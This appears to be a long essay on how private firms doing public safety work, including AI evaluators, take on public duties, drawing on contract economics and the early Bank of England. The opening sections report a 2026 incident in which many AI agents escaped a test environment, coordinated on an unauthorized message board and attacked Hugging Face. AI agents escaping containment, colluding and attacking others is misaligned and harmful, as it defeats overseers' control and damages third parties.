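# How private firms that take on government safety roles acquire public obligations

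## What does it mean for a private firm to become partly public?

A private firm becomes partly public when it remains privately owned but takes on duties to the public or the state that ordinary companies do not have. This often starts when the firm takes on work that a government needs done. Private executives already run prisons, schools and parts of national defense, and *Quasipublic Executives* (Camara and Gowder, 2006) singles out these fields. Once a firm does such work, officials, courts and customers may begin to judge it by the standards of a government office. Artificial intelligence is a recent example. Governments want to know what advanced AI models can do and whether their developers describe the risks honestly, and private organizations do much of the testing that could show this.

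One of these organizations is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that AI companies bring in to test their models. Testing was its main work, but it now also does part of the job of an accident investigator. In July 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. METR and a second nonprofit, Redwood Research, reviewed the episode, and their findings came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Less than three weeks later, ten members of the House of Representatives cited the review in a letter to their leaders. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*, they noted that some 1,200 supposedly isolated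 agents had traded messages on an unauthorized board and that about 700 of them joined the attack, and they urged Congress to respond to such "warning shots". METR also keeps a record of similar events, which lists 44 according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Scale AI has offered its services to more than one government. The US AI Safety Institute, a part of the Commerce Department that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), chose Scale as its first independent evaluator. The company's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes an arrangement in which a developer can test its model once and, if it wishes, share the results with a network of safety institutes in ten nations. Scale hoped to set up similar programs with other members of that network.

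None of this is a legal duty yet. METR chose to publish and to keep its list, and Scale was advertising a voluntary service. But lawmakers already rely on METR's findings, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that six large technology companies signed a White House document in September 2026 pledging to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. As more people plan around a service, it becomes harder for the provider to treat it as optional.

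### Functions, obligations and privileges

A *public function* is a task done on the public's behalf that a government would otherwise do or be responsible for, such as safety inspection. Scale AI defended its own role in similar terms, arguing that without outside testers, governments would have to build costly testing facilities themselves. Scale AI has a commercial interest in this argument, but whether a government would otherwise have to do the work is the right criterion. Testing a model only to improve a company's product is not a public function, but the same test starts to become one when a government relies on the result to write standards.

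American officials have no single definition of their own. The executive branch uses one, in a budget-office document called Circular A-76, to decide which work to contract out. Judges use another, the "public function" test, to decide whether the Constitution binds a private party. *What Is Public?* compares the two and finds them in tension. Philosophers disagree about a more basic question, whether some work is public by nature. Volokh (2026) discusses the opposing view, the "interchangeability assumption", which holds that either a public or a private body could in principle perform any function, so only competence should decide between them. The definition above takes no side, because it depends on who would otherwise do the work, not on who ought to.

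A *public obligation* is a duty to the public or the state beyond what an ordinary company owes. A *privilege* is an advantage that the state gives a firm and denies to others, such as a legal monopoly, exclusive access or protection from lawsuits. Watson (2026), in *Reining in Big Tech Corporations*, argues that the corporate form is a gift of the state, since incorporation confers legal personhood, a potentially endless life and locked-in capital. But every corporation receives that gift, so it cannot explain why one firm owes more than its rivals.

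METR's position at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a harder case. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Few of METR's rivals have similar access. But because Anthropic grants this access rather than a government, it is not a privilege in the sense used here. It would become one if a government reserved such access for evaluators it chose.

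A *quasi-public firm* is a privately owned firm that carries lasting public obligations. "Firm" here includes nonprofits such as METR, which have no shareholders but do enter contracts and need funders. *Quasi-public drift* is the gradual and largely unplanned growth of a private firm's public obligations. The term is a neutral description, not an established term in law or economics. One likely cause of the drift is that contracts for public work cannot cover every situation (economists call them incomplete contracts), so a firm can later face demands that were not in the original contract.

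### Five kinds of public obligation

"Public obligation" is too vague to check against a real case, so it helps to break it into five duties.

| Obligation | What an ordinary company may do | What a firm under the obligation must do |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity of service | Drop a service that no longer pays | Keep the service running, or arrange a handover before leaving |
| Even-handed treatment | Pick its customers and vary its terms | Serve all who qualify, on like terms |
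| Disclosure | Keep findings private unless a general law requires otherwise | Report or publish them, even when they embarrass the firm or its client |
| Fair procedure | Decide as it likes within its contracts | Give the people affected notice, reasons and a chance to object |
| Public need before profit | Put staff and equipment to their most profitable use | Give way when an urgent public use conflicts with a better-paying one |

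Several of these overlap with older lists. *Extending Public Accountability Through Privatization* (Freeman, 2006) names accountability, due process, equality and rationality as norms that private contractors might adopt from government.

Disclosure is the easiest of the five to check for AI companies, because the ordinary baseline, set out in CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, is fairly clear. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, and all 50 states require notice of certain data breaches. As of September 2026, no federal rule generally required a company to reveal dangerous behavior it discovered in testing. If one developer alone had to report every attempted escape by its models, its obligation would exceed the baseline.

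Government's baseline for disclosure is higher, but it does not extend easily to private firms. The US Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records, applies to agencies, and the definition Hammitt quotes ranges from executive departments to government-controlled corporations. A private evaluator's files do not fit easily within that definition. *Private Government and the Transparency Deficit*, by Aman and Rookard, proposes that disclosure depend on how much a document matters to the public instead of who wrote it or holds it. Under that rule, a firm could acquire a disclosure duty simply by taking on public work.

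A habit, such as METR's practice of listing incidents, is also weaker evidence than a duty. Apollo Research, another evaluator, has gone further by announcing that it will publish two reports under its November 2026 agreement with OpenAI (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Even a firm promise to publish may bind the two parties only to each other, and members of the public might have no way to insist on seeing the reports.

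### Four changes that look similar

A quasi-public firm keeps its private owners, whereas nationalization changes who owns the firm. The British government's takeover of the Royal Bank of Scotland, meant to prevent the bank's collapse, made the state an owner. Crooked Timber's *Privatization as State Transformation* (2016) notes that governments usually try to return such businesses to the private sector as quickly as they can. Political control can also tighten without a change in ownership. In 2010, after the financial crisis, Walker and Bozeman observed that banks, long the model of private business, had come under far more outside political control.

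Ordinary regulation, such as the four-day rule on cybersecurity incidents, applies to every firm of a given kind. A California law that CNA describes is a harder case, since it requires AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish their assessments of certain catastrophic risks. Few companies are that large, but the law covers any that crosses the threshold and gives none of them a special role in return. Drift attaches to a particular firm because of the work it does or the privilege it holds. This distinction is harder to draw in an industry with only two or three firms, and it then matters whether another firm that took over the role would also take on the duty.

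Capture occurs when firms bend the decisions of the public body that oversees them towards their own interests. Watson thinks the largest technology platforms increasingly influence and even control what states decide, and *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), an essay on AI and international law, likewise describes economic and political power moving from governments to companies. The economist Wagner (2006), in *Retrogressive regime drift within a theory of emergent order*, gives the example of an established firm that supports a public body whose rules hurt a would-be competitor. Drift works in the opposite direction, with the public getting more out of the firm. Both can happen at once, since a company may accept new reporting duties and also help to write them. A public role is therefore poor evidence of public obligation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going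 rogue* points out that AI companies under outside review still largely control what reviewers see and what reaches the public.

The last process that can be mistaken for quasi-public drift is what a Harvard Law Review chapter on AI companies calls "amoral drift", in which commercial pressure leads a company that set out to serve the public to serve its investors instead. This is nearly the opposite of quasi-public drift, although one developer could undergo both if it weakened a founding promise while taking on new duties under a government contract. Companies can also weaken their commitments to outsiders. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-level access, and thezvi argues that the agreements OpenAI signed in November fall short of that pledge.

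### Neighboring ideas in law, economics and public administration

Adolf Berle, a lawyer, and Gardiner Means, an economist, used the term "quasi-public corporation" in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932) for a large company whose shares the investing public holds so widely that the owners no longer control it. As Dissent's *The Corporation in America* summarizes the point, the shareholders' only real power is to sell. A soap maker that does nothing for the state could be quasi-public in this sense, but METR could not, because it has no shareholders. Bratton quotes Berle and Means's view that corporate leaders should offer, among other things, "reasonable service to their public". They derived those duties from the size of the corporation and the freedom of its managers, whereas drift starts from a task or a privilege.

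In his work from 1987 onward, Barry Bozeman, a scholar of public administration, defines an organization's "publicness" as the extent to which political authority influences it, whoever owns it. *Putting Together the Publicness Puzzle* contrasts this with the older habit of classifying organizations as public or private by ownership alone. On Bozeman's scale, an evaluator funded by government contracts is more public than one funded by donations, even if both are private nonprofits. However, an organization can be under strong political influence without having matching obligations to the public. A ministry might fund a laboratory entirely and still let it keep every result secret. *Integrative Publicness* (Bozeman and Moulton 2011) makes a related distinction between "empirical" publicness, the mix of political and economic authority over an organization, and "normative" publicness, which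 concerns the public values it ought to serve.

The legal scholar Jody Freeman comes closest to describing the bargain that underlies drift. She wrote about extending public-law norms through privatization in 2003, and in a 2006 chapter she defines "publicization" as a process in which companies and other private bodies take on more of the aims usually left to government. They do so "as the price of access to lucrative opportunities", meaning paid work that the state might otherwise do itself. In *Contracting State*, she expected that as governments outsourced more, pressure would grow for their contracts to include norms of fairness and accountability. Gilmour and Jensen feared the opposite, warning in *Reinventing Government Accountability* (1998) that handing public functions to private parties can let officials escape legal responsibility for actions the state permits or pays for. Freeman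 herself claims only that privatization *might* spread public norms if legislatures, agencies and courts use their oversight well. Publicization can thus be a policy in which a firm's duties are agreed in advance, whereas drift concerns duties that the bargain left out.

Some hybrids have public duties from the start. Moe's *The Emerging Federal Quasi Government* counts hundreds of bodies, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae, that combine legal features of government and business and that Congress and presidents have used deliberately. Because their original duties were planned, only unplanned duties added later would count as drift.

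Richard Wagner's "entangled political economy" raises a problem for the idea that a private firm can become partly public, because if the two realms were never distinct, it is unclear what the firm is moving away from. *Pandemic Politics within a System of Entangled Political Economy* (Podemska-Mikluch and Wagner, 2020) describes political and economic bodies as interacting continually, sometimes to mutual advantage and sometimes not, without ever forming distinct realms. Wagner contrasts this with the usual view, which he calls "additive", in which politics intervenes in markets from outside to correct their failures. *Entanglement through the TARP and NRA* (Smith, Wagner and Yandle, 2011) applies the idea of entanglement to the 2008 bank rescue and a New Deal recovery agency. Freeman had already reached a similar position by a different argument in a 2000 New York University Law Review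 article, which held that there is no purely private or purely public realm, only negotiated relationships.

We can identify drift by comparing what a firm owes with what similar firms owe at the same time and with what it owed before, even if it was never purely private. Wagner's earlier work describes how an arrangement can change while its outward form stays the same. His example is Aid to Families with Dependent Children, an American welfare program that began by helping widows and served quite different families by the time Congress replaced it. A firm's duties may likewise multiply while its charter and owners stay the same.

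### Developers and evaluators

The AI firms that matter for this question are *developers*, which build advanced AI models, and *evaluators*, which are outside organizations that test a developer's models or practices.

Developers have the stronger bargaining position because they own the models, hold the information and have many customers besides the state. They would most plausibly acquire new obligations because an agency cannot easily do without a model, or because of fear about what the model can do. Dependence would lead to demands for continued service and for priority in an emergency, and fear would lead to demands for disclosure. So far the federal government has mostly made requests rather than imposed requirements. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reports that a June 2026 executive order asked developers to voluntarily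 let the government review models before release.

An evaluator sells judgments that are worth little unless outsiders trust them. It therefore almost has to treat developers evenly, give a company that disputes a result a fair procedure, and disclose what its tests found. But evaluators are in a weak position to meet these obligations. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, with no settled answer to who should pay them. Financial ties are already causing friction. Anthropic named Accenture as an embedded evaluator although the two companies run a joint business group, while a group of evaluators argued in an open letter, reported by Tom's Guide, that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

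Access is the other constraint on evaluators. UA.News reports that Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers. The bottom tier needs Anthropic's permission to publish, and the middle tier does not. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, may also explain publicly what Anthropic asked it to remove. Apollo's terms at OpenAI are tighter in one respect, because Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may not, however, demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. Because a developer holds the facts, it could meet a legal duty to disclose on its own, but an evaluator under the same duty would also need a right of access that the developer could not withdraw.

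At a House hearing on 2 December 2026, subcommittee members indicated that existing law might already be enough to deal with AI-driven cyber threats (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*). If that view prevails more widely, Congress may not create new obligations for either kind of firm, and they will have to come mainly from contracts, state law and the expectations of people who rely on the firms.

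## Why do contracts for public work leave room for new duties?

A government that hires a private firm for safety work has to describe the work before anyone knows exactly what it will involve, so the contract leaves some questions open. Economists had little formal theory about such gaps until the 1980s. Hart (2017) recalls in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, that economists had until then studied contracts that cover everything that can happen, although lawyers had long known that real contracts leave out important things.

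### What a safety contract cannot settle in advance

Nobody can list all the risks when a contract is signed. An agreement to test AI models signed in early 2026 is unlikely to have covered an episode like the attack on Hugging Face that July. After such an event, somebody has to decide whether the evaluator must investigate, who pays for the extra work, and whether the public may read the results.

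Even a risk that both sides foresee can be hard to describe in terms a court could apply. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, point out that the parties may be unable to describe future circumstances in enough detail for an outsider to verify later which ones occurred. Economists therefore distinguish what the parties can observe from what they can prove. An official and an evaluator may both know that a round of testing was careless, but if the evaluator ran every test on the list, a judge may find no breach. If the contract instead required "thorough" testing, the judge would have to decide whether the testing was thorough.

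Contracts for private prisons define some duties precisely and leave others open. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines the standards of the American Correctional Association, which accredits prisons and whose rules many contracts borrow. The association had 463 standards for adult institutions, 38 of them mandatory. The food standards specified calories and the time between meals, but most of the others required a prison to have a written policy on a subject without saying what the policy should contain. The rule on physical force allowed it for self-defense and a few other purposes "only as a last resort", and one Tennessee contract let guards use non-deadly force to enforce any institutional order.

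A detention center in Elizabeth, New Jersey, shows how a contractor can use that latitude. The contract specified what types of workers the operator, ESMOR, should hire, but ESMOR could comply and still hire guards who had previously watched over goods in warehouses. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. But ESMOR had also broken the contract's training requirements, and the immigration service had done little about it. Part of the failure was therefore that the government didn't enforce the contract it had, which a more complete contract would not have fixed.

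A rule requiring AI developers to keep a written testing policy would resemble the prison standards. An inspector could easily check that the policy exists but would learn little about whether the testing is any good.

Testing methods also change, so a contract that fixes the tests may require the evaluator to keep running them after new models have made them uninformative. A contract that leaves the choice of tests open gives the evaluator discretion that the government may later want to limit. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms about selling to the US Defense Department, and concluded that flexible, negotiated and iterative contracts attract them more than fixed requirements do. The study concerns military sales rather than safety evaluation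 and predates the current testing arrangements, but it suggests that the parties leave some gaps in contracts deliberately because both expect to learn during the work.

### Who decides when the contract does not

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divided contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract lists, and *residual control rights*, which are the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open. They assigned the residual rights to whoever owns the asset. Their simplest example is a publisher that has ordered a fixed number of copies of a book and then finds that a second printing would be profitable. If the contract has no clause on further printings, the printer, as owner of the press, decides whether to do one. The publisher can probably still get the extra copies, but the printer can charge more for them.

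By the same rule, an evaluator that owns its test problems, software and records decides who may see them unless it has signed away that right. If the contract doesn't mention the raw logs of a test, a ministry that wants them has to ask the evaluator. If the ministry owned the tests and hired people to run them, it would decide who could see the logs. Grossman and Hart draw a similar distinction in insurance between independent agents, who own their client lists, and employed agents, who don't.

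By itself, a gap in the contract gives a private owner more freedom and no new duty, so it can't fully explain quasi-public drift. The owner acquires a duty only if the state has something the owner wants, such as a renewal or exclusive access, or if the state changes the law, which ordinary customers can't do. Hart and colleagues note that any regulatory policy can count as an incomplete contract, and vice versa. On that view, a new rule aimed at an existing contractor revises the contract without the contractor's consent.

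### A worked example of hold-up

*Hold-up* means forcing better terms after a deal is made by exploiting the other side's sunk investment, which is money it can no longer recover. Hart illustrates it with a power plant built next to a coal mine. Ten years into their contract, the plant's owner discovers that the plant needs low-ash coal, which the contract does not require and which costs more to produce. The mine's owner can demand a high price for the switch because bringing coal from elsewhere would be very expensive. A plant owner who expects this may build midway between several mines, even though transport will then cost more every year.

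The same thing can happen to an evaluator. Suppose it could build a set of secure tests for $6 million, and the tests would be worth $10 million to one government and nothing to anyone else. Building them would create $4 million of value. But nobody can describe the finished tests well enough to enforce a price in advance, so the two sides settle the price afterwards. By then the evaluator has already spent its $6 million, so they bargain over the whole $10 million. If they split it equally, as Hart and colleagues assume in their model, the evaluator receives $5 million and loses $1 million. Because the evaluator expects this loss, it does not build the tests, and the $4 million of value is never created.

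An exclusive long-term role can restore the evaluator's incentive to build the tests. Suppose the tests stay useful for a second year and are worth another $10 million. Without a promise of exclusivity, the government could give the second year's work to a rival that had copied the method, so the evaluator could count on only one payment of $5 million. If the government promises the evaluator exclusive work for both years, the evaluator expects two such payments. It then builds the tests and makes a profit of $4 million, while the government gains $10 million.

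The government now has reasons to ask for duties in return. It has given up the option of hiring a rival, so an evaluator that threatened to stop work during an emergency could demand whatever price it wanted. The government therefore has reason to require continuity of service. It also has reason to require even-handed treatment, because developers that need a test result have nowhere else to go. The evaluator expects a profit of $4 million, so when it signs the contract it would accept duties costing up to that amount.

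After the first year, the government has more room to add duties. The evaluator has spent $6 million, earned $5 million, and expects $5 million more. If the government finds a gap in the contract and makes a new duty the condition for continuing, the evaluator is better off accepting any duty that costs less than the $5 million still to come. With a duty costing $4.5 million, it would lose $500,000 over the two years, compared with $1 million if it quit. A firm can thus end up with heavier obligations than it would have accepted at the start, without anyone breaking the contract. Exclusivity therefore encourages investment only as long as firms trust the government to keep its later demands moderate.

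### Why a government might keep the firm private and add duties

Hold-up explains why firms and governments bargain again, but not why a government dissatisfied with a contractor would leave the work in private hands. Hart and colleagues built a model of that choice. A manager runs a facility, such as a prison, and can put effort into two things. Effort *e* on cutting costs saves *c(e)* but lowers quality by *b(e)*. Effort *i* on improving quality adds *β(i)*, after deducting what the improvement costs to provide. Each unit of effort costs the manager one unit of money. Compared with the basic service in the contract, society's net gain is therefore

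*c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i*.

Both sides can see what the manager does, but no court can verify it, so the contract cannot reward or forbid it. Ownership of the facility therefore matters, because the owner can approve changes. In the conditions below, a prime mark stands for the extra gain from a little more effort.

- In the ideal, or first-best, case the manager weighs every effect: *c′(e) − b′(e) = 1* and *β′(i) = 1*.
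- A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone, keeps the whole saving and ignores the harm to quality. For a quality improvement the owner has to negotiate payment with the government and gets half the gain. The conditions are *c′(e) = 1* and *½β′(i) = 1*.
- A public employee needs permission for both kinds of change, so the harm to quality enters the bargaining. But the employee gets only a fraction *λ/2* of any gain: *(λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1* and *(λ/2)β′(i) = 1*.

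*λ* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how hard the employee is to replace. At *λ* = 0.5, the government could get half the value of an employee's idea by having someone else carry it out. The employee bargains over the other half and ends up with a quarter of the idea's total value.

An example shows how the comparison works. Let *c* = 2√*e*, *β* = 2√*i* and *λ* = 0.5. Cost-cutting harms quality by *b* = 1.2√*e* in a mild case and *b* = 1.6√*e* in a severe one.

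| Arrangement | Cost-cutting effort, mild case | Quality effort | Net surplus, mild case | Net surplus, severe case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-best | 0.16 | 1 | 1.16 | 1.04 |
| Private owner | 1 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Public employee | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

The private owner cuts costs more than six times as hard as would be ideal, while the public employee barely cuts them. Private provision comes out slightly ahead in the mild case, because the owner also works harder on quality, but does much worse in the severe case. The two arrangements do equally well when cost-cutting destroys about 62 percent of what it saves, so a modest error in estimating the harm could reverse the choice. If the employee were impossible to replace (*λ* = 1), public provision would yield 0.87 in the mild case, well above private provision.

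Hart and colleagues assume that each further unit of cost-cutting does at least as much harm as the one before, but with these functions it does less. The conditions still identify the best choices because the net saving *c − b* grows by a smaller amount with each further unit.

Hart and colleagues reach similar conclusions when they apply the general model to real services. They favor private garbage collection, where cutting corners does little damage, and private weapons production, where the buyer can write performance requirements into the contract. They lean towards public prisons, though they admit the evidence is thin. A Tennessee evaluation found 214 injuries to prisoners and staff in a private prison over fifteen months, compared with 21 and 51 in two state prisons, but differences in reporting may explain part of the gap. The evaluation also rated all three prisons as high quality.

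The model can also be extended to a third arrangement, a private firm with an added duty, which Hart and colleagues do not work through. Suppose an accident reveals which kind of corner-cutting does the damage, and the government can now write an enforceable rule that holds it to the first-best level. The firm keeps its stronger incentive to improve quality, and net surplus rises to 0.91 in the mild case and 0.79 in the severe one, well above either of the other two arrangements. This is the best economic argument for letting a firm's duties grow. It depends on the rule being cheap to enforce and set at about the right level, and on information that neither side had when they signed the contract.

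Timing can matter more than efficiency when the possible harm is very large. In their discussion of police and armed forces, Hart and colleagues imagine a private company that owns a country's nuclear weapons. A government that suspects one of its generals of treason can dismiss him at once, but it would have to wait for a private owner to clearly breach its contract, and that might be too late. A government that depends on a private company to guard dangerous AI capabilities has the same reason to want inspection rights and early warning, which would let it act before anything goes wrong.

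### Loyalty and unwritten promises

Hart and colleagues also apply the idea of hold-up to foreign policy. If a private company ran the State Department, it could demand payment every time the government changed its policy towards another country. Oliver Williamson, an economist who had studied contracting for decades, saw a different danger in a 1999 article comparing public and private bureaucracies. He argued that a government mainly needs *probity* from its diplomats, meaning loyalty and rectitude in carrying out the state's business, which it can't secure by paying more.

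The need for probity explains duties that a model of cost and quality would miss. An evaluator might run excellent tests cheaply and still tell a developer which weaknesses worry officials most. Rules about confidentiality and conflicts of interest address that risk. They also help explain the evaluators' open letter about business ties.

Contracts leave many of these expectations unwritten. In a 2002 article on relational contracts, George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy analyzed informal agreements that hold because each side values its future dealings with the other. A party keeps an unwritten promise as long as it would gain less from breaking it than the relationship is worth. Suppose an evaluator has always briefed officials within a day of a serious finding, although its contract does not require this and the practice costs $1 million a year. If stopping would put a renewal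 worth $3 million at risk, the evaluator will keep briefing them, so the practice becomes a duty in effect even though no court would enforce it.

By the same arithmetic, such a duty will fail when the firm has little to lose by neglecting it, because it is about to leave the market or has better-paying customers. Unwritten duties should therefore bind a small evaluator that depends on one government's contracts more tightly than a large developer that sells to millions of people.

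Economists disagree about whether ownership affects how well reputation enforces implicit agreements. Grossman and Hart saw no clear link, because they thought reputation would help enforce such agreements whether two firms merged or stayed separate. Baker and his co-authors found one, because ownership affects how much each side can gain by breaking its word. An evaluator that owns its tests can leave and take them with it. If the government owns the tests, the evaluator's threat to leave is weaker, but the government can more easily withhold a promised reward.

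### Could a cleverer contract close the gaps?

The argument so far assumes that unforeseen events make contracts incomplete. Maskin and Tirole (1999) challenged that assumption in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*. In the standard models, the parties cannot describe what will happen, yet they can calculate what they will earn from it. The evaluator in the worked example does not know which tests the government will need, but it knows that it will end up with $5 million. Maskin and Tirole argued that parties who can forecast their payoffs that well could write a contract about the payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

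An evaluator and a ministry could do this by agreeing on a price of $8 million for some test next year that is worth $10 million to the ministry. They name the test when the new risk appears. But the ministry may understate what a test is worth, and the evaluator may propose a cheap one. Maskin and Tirole therefore add a procedure of proposals and claims, designed so that each side does best by telling the truth. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, such a contract does as well as one that describes every event in advance, provided the parties can commit not to renegotiate. If they cannot, the result still holds in the models economists usually study, as long as both sides are at least slightly averse to risk.

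Oliver Hart and John Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model meant to give the idea of incompleteness a rigorous basis. In their model, when the parties cannot commit to not renegotiating and the range of things they might need is very wide, a detailed contract may achieve no more than having none. Maskin and Tirole themselves list the paper among those in which the best complete contract is "no contract at all".

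For public work, the weakest part of the objection is the assumption that the parties can commit never to reopen the terms. A legislature can usually repeal what an earlier one enacted, and officials who have just lived through an accident will not feel bound by such a promise. Forecasting is also difficult, because the parties to a safety contract would have to assign probabilities to the payoffs from accidents of a kind that has never happened. Maskin and Tirole assume that both sides hold the same probabilities, and they conjecture that their result would still hold if the two sides disagreed.

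They do not deny that the costs of writing and enforcing contracts matter in practice. In *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, Maskin (2002) called the literature's insights about ownership valuable but repeated the objection to its foundations. Their argument weakens the claim that gaps are logically unavoidable, but quasi-public drift requires only that real contracts have gaps, and the prison contracts plainly did.

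### From a gap to an expectation

Together, these ideas predict a sequence of five steps: gap, event, renegotiation, precedent, expectation. For example, an evaluator's contract might cover testing models but not mention accidents, which leaves a gap. An AI agent then escapes during a test, and officials ask the evaluator to investigate why. The evaluator agrees in exchange for a longer contract. When the next accident happens, both sides start from the terms they used last time, so the first investigation has become a precedent. Eventually legislators and developers expect the evaluator to investigate and plan accordingly. Refusing would now hurt the evaluator far more than it would have the first time, and the next written contract may list investigation among its tasks.

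Economic theory supports some of these steps better than others. Models of hold-up explain in detail how a gap in a contract leads to renegotiation. They explain little about precedent, because Grossman and Hart, like many who followed them, treat the relationship as a single deal with one round of renegotiation. The last two steps rest on the theory of relational contracts, which explains why a settled expectation holds but explains less about how people come to share it.

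If a real case fits this sequence, the duty should be missing from the original agreement, first appear after an identifiable event, and survive into later rounds after the people who negotiated it have left. Industry-wide rules do not count as drift, and neither do planned duties, even those that take effect only after an event. Hart describes venture capital contracts that give the investor control if a start-up's earnings or net worth fall below a set level, even if the founder has broken no promise. A safety contract could likewise give the state control of all test records after a serious accident. The firm's duties would then grow after the event, but on terms it had accepted beforehand.

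The theory does not predict whether the firm or the state gains at each round, because that depends on what each would have if the talks failed. An evaluator with a single government customer has few alternatives and will probably concede a lot. A developer whose model an agency cannot do without may get more money or a new privilege and take on few extra duties. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested that kind of bargaining power. Both sides can also gain. *Paying for Privilege* (Broz and Grossman 2003) found that the Bank of England's share price typically rose after charter renewals that Parliament had sought because it needed money.

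Owning the firm would not always give the state more bargaining power. Hart points out that buying the coal mine achieves little if only its manager can run it, since the manager can then demand a huge raise. Much of an evaluator's value may likewise come from a few skilled people who could resign the day after a government took it over.

A deal that benefits the officials who negotiate it may not benefit the public. In the basic version of their model, Hart and colleagues assume an official who acts entirely in society's interest. When they drop that assumption, a corrupt politician always prefers to privatize, because a private owner who expects a share of the future surplus will pay a larger bribe than a public manager with no job security. Similarly, in a renegotiation, the firm could keep its privilege and the official could collect a favor, while the public gets a duty that is written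 into the contract but mostly not carried out.

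## How did the Bank of England and the East India Company become public institutions?

The Bank of England and the East India Company both began as private companies with special privileges from the English state, and both took on public duties that their original bargains with the state never mentioned. The Bank started in 1694 to lend the government money for a war, and became the institution that other banks turned to in a crisis. The Company started in 1600 to trade, and came to tax and govern much of India. The state eventually took over the work of both.

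### A loan in exchange for a charter

In the early 1690s England was at war with France, and investors did not trust the government to repay them. *The Origins of Central Banking* (Broz 1998) reports that in 1692 the government tried to raise £1 million by selling life annuities that paid 10 percent, but got only £108,000. Two years later a small group of London creditors proposed that investors lend the government £1.2 million at 8 percent and in return be allowed to form a bank. Investors subscribed the whole sum within ten days.

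The government paid the new Bank £100,000 a year, made up of £96,000 in interest and a £4,000 management fee. The Bank could also issue notes up to the amount of its capital and lend them to private borrowers. Broz calculates that if it lent them all at 8 percent, it would earn more than 16 percent on its capital. He thinks the extra profit explains why the loan succeeded after the annuities had failed. Better public credit would benefit everyone, including people who lent nothing, so lenders needed a private reward.

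The charter guaranteed the Bank only eleven years. From August 1705 the government could give a year's notice, repay the loan and close the Bank, but the Bank could never demand its money back. Accounts differ on what privileges the Bank had at the start. Broz and Grossman write that it had no exclusive rights in 1694 apart from the legal standing of its notes, but Broz's earlier article lists several, including the sole right to lend to the government.

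The Bank of England's charter did not stop Parliament from chartering a competitor, the Land Bank, in 1695. The Land Bank never opened, because its promoters could not raise the loan they had promised the government. At the next negotiation, in 1697, the Bank of England obtained a promise that Parliament would allow no other bank while the Bank of England existed. Private partnerships needed no permission from Parliament and kept competing, so in 1708 the Bank secured a ban on banks with more than six partners. Six partners could raise far less capital than a company with many shareholders.

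The table, which follows Broz and Grossman's summary, shows what each side got from the original charter and its nine renewals.

| Charter | Could end from | Money | Banking privileges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1694 | 1705 | Bank lends £1.2 million at 8% | Right to form a company and issue notes |
| 1697 | 1710 | Bank absorbs about £800,000 of government debt then trading at a 40% discount | No other chartered bank; profits exempt from tax |
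| 1708 | 1732 | Bank lends £400,000 without interest | No bank with more than six partners |
| 1713 | 1742 | Bank circulates £1.2 million of short-term government bills for a fee | Bans repeated |
| 1742 | 1764 | Bank lends £1.6 million without interest | Exclusive position reasserted |
| 1764 | 1786 | Bank pays £110,000 and lends £1 million at 3% | Bans repeated |
| 1781 | 1812 | Bank lends £2 million at 3% | Privileges reasserted |
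| 1800 | 1833 | Bank lends £3 million without interest for six years | Bans repeated and clarified |
| 1833 | 1855 | Government repays a quarter of its debt to the Bank | Larger banks may take deposits in and near London |
| 1844 | 1855 | None listed | Monopoly of note issue confirmed |

For over a century the two sides exchanged money for protection from competition, and members of Parliament argued mainly about the price. In 1781, with five years left on the old charter, George Savile complained that the government was selling several million pounds' worth of monopoly profit for £150,000 during a war, when it could not hold out for better terms. Lord North, the prime minister, estimated the public's gain at £300,000 to £500,000. The renewal passed by 109 votes to 30.

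None of the terms in the table required the Bank to lend to other banks in a crisis, although this later became its most important public duty.

### What nine renewals can show

Broz and Grossman tested whether the government's need for money explains when the renewals happened. Parliament sometimes waited until it was free to end the charter, but in 1713 it renewed 19 years early. They used a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard method for studying how long something lasts. It estimates the chance that an event happens in a given year, provided it has not happened already. Here the event is the replacement of one charter by the next:

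*h(t) = h₀(t) × 0.934ˢ*

The baseline *h₀(t)* is the chance of a new charter *t* years into the old one when the government's budget balances. The variable *s* is the government's surplus in percentage points, calculated as (revenue − spending) ÷ (revenue + spending). Each extra point of surplus multiplies the chance by 0.934, a cut of 6.6 percent. Broz and Grossman also give 6.6 percent as the increase for each extra point of deficit, but dividing by 0.934 gives an increase of 7.1 percent.

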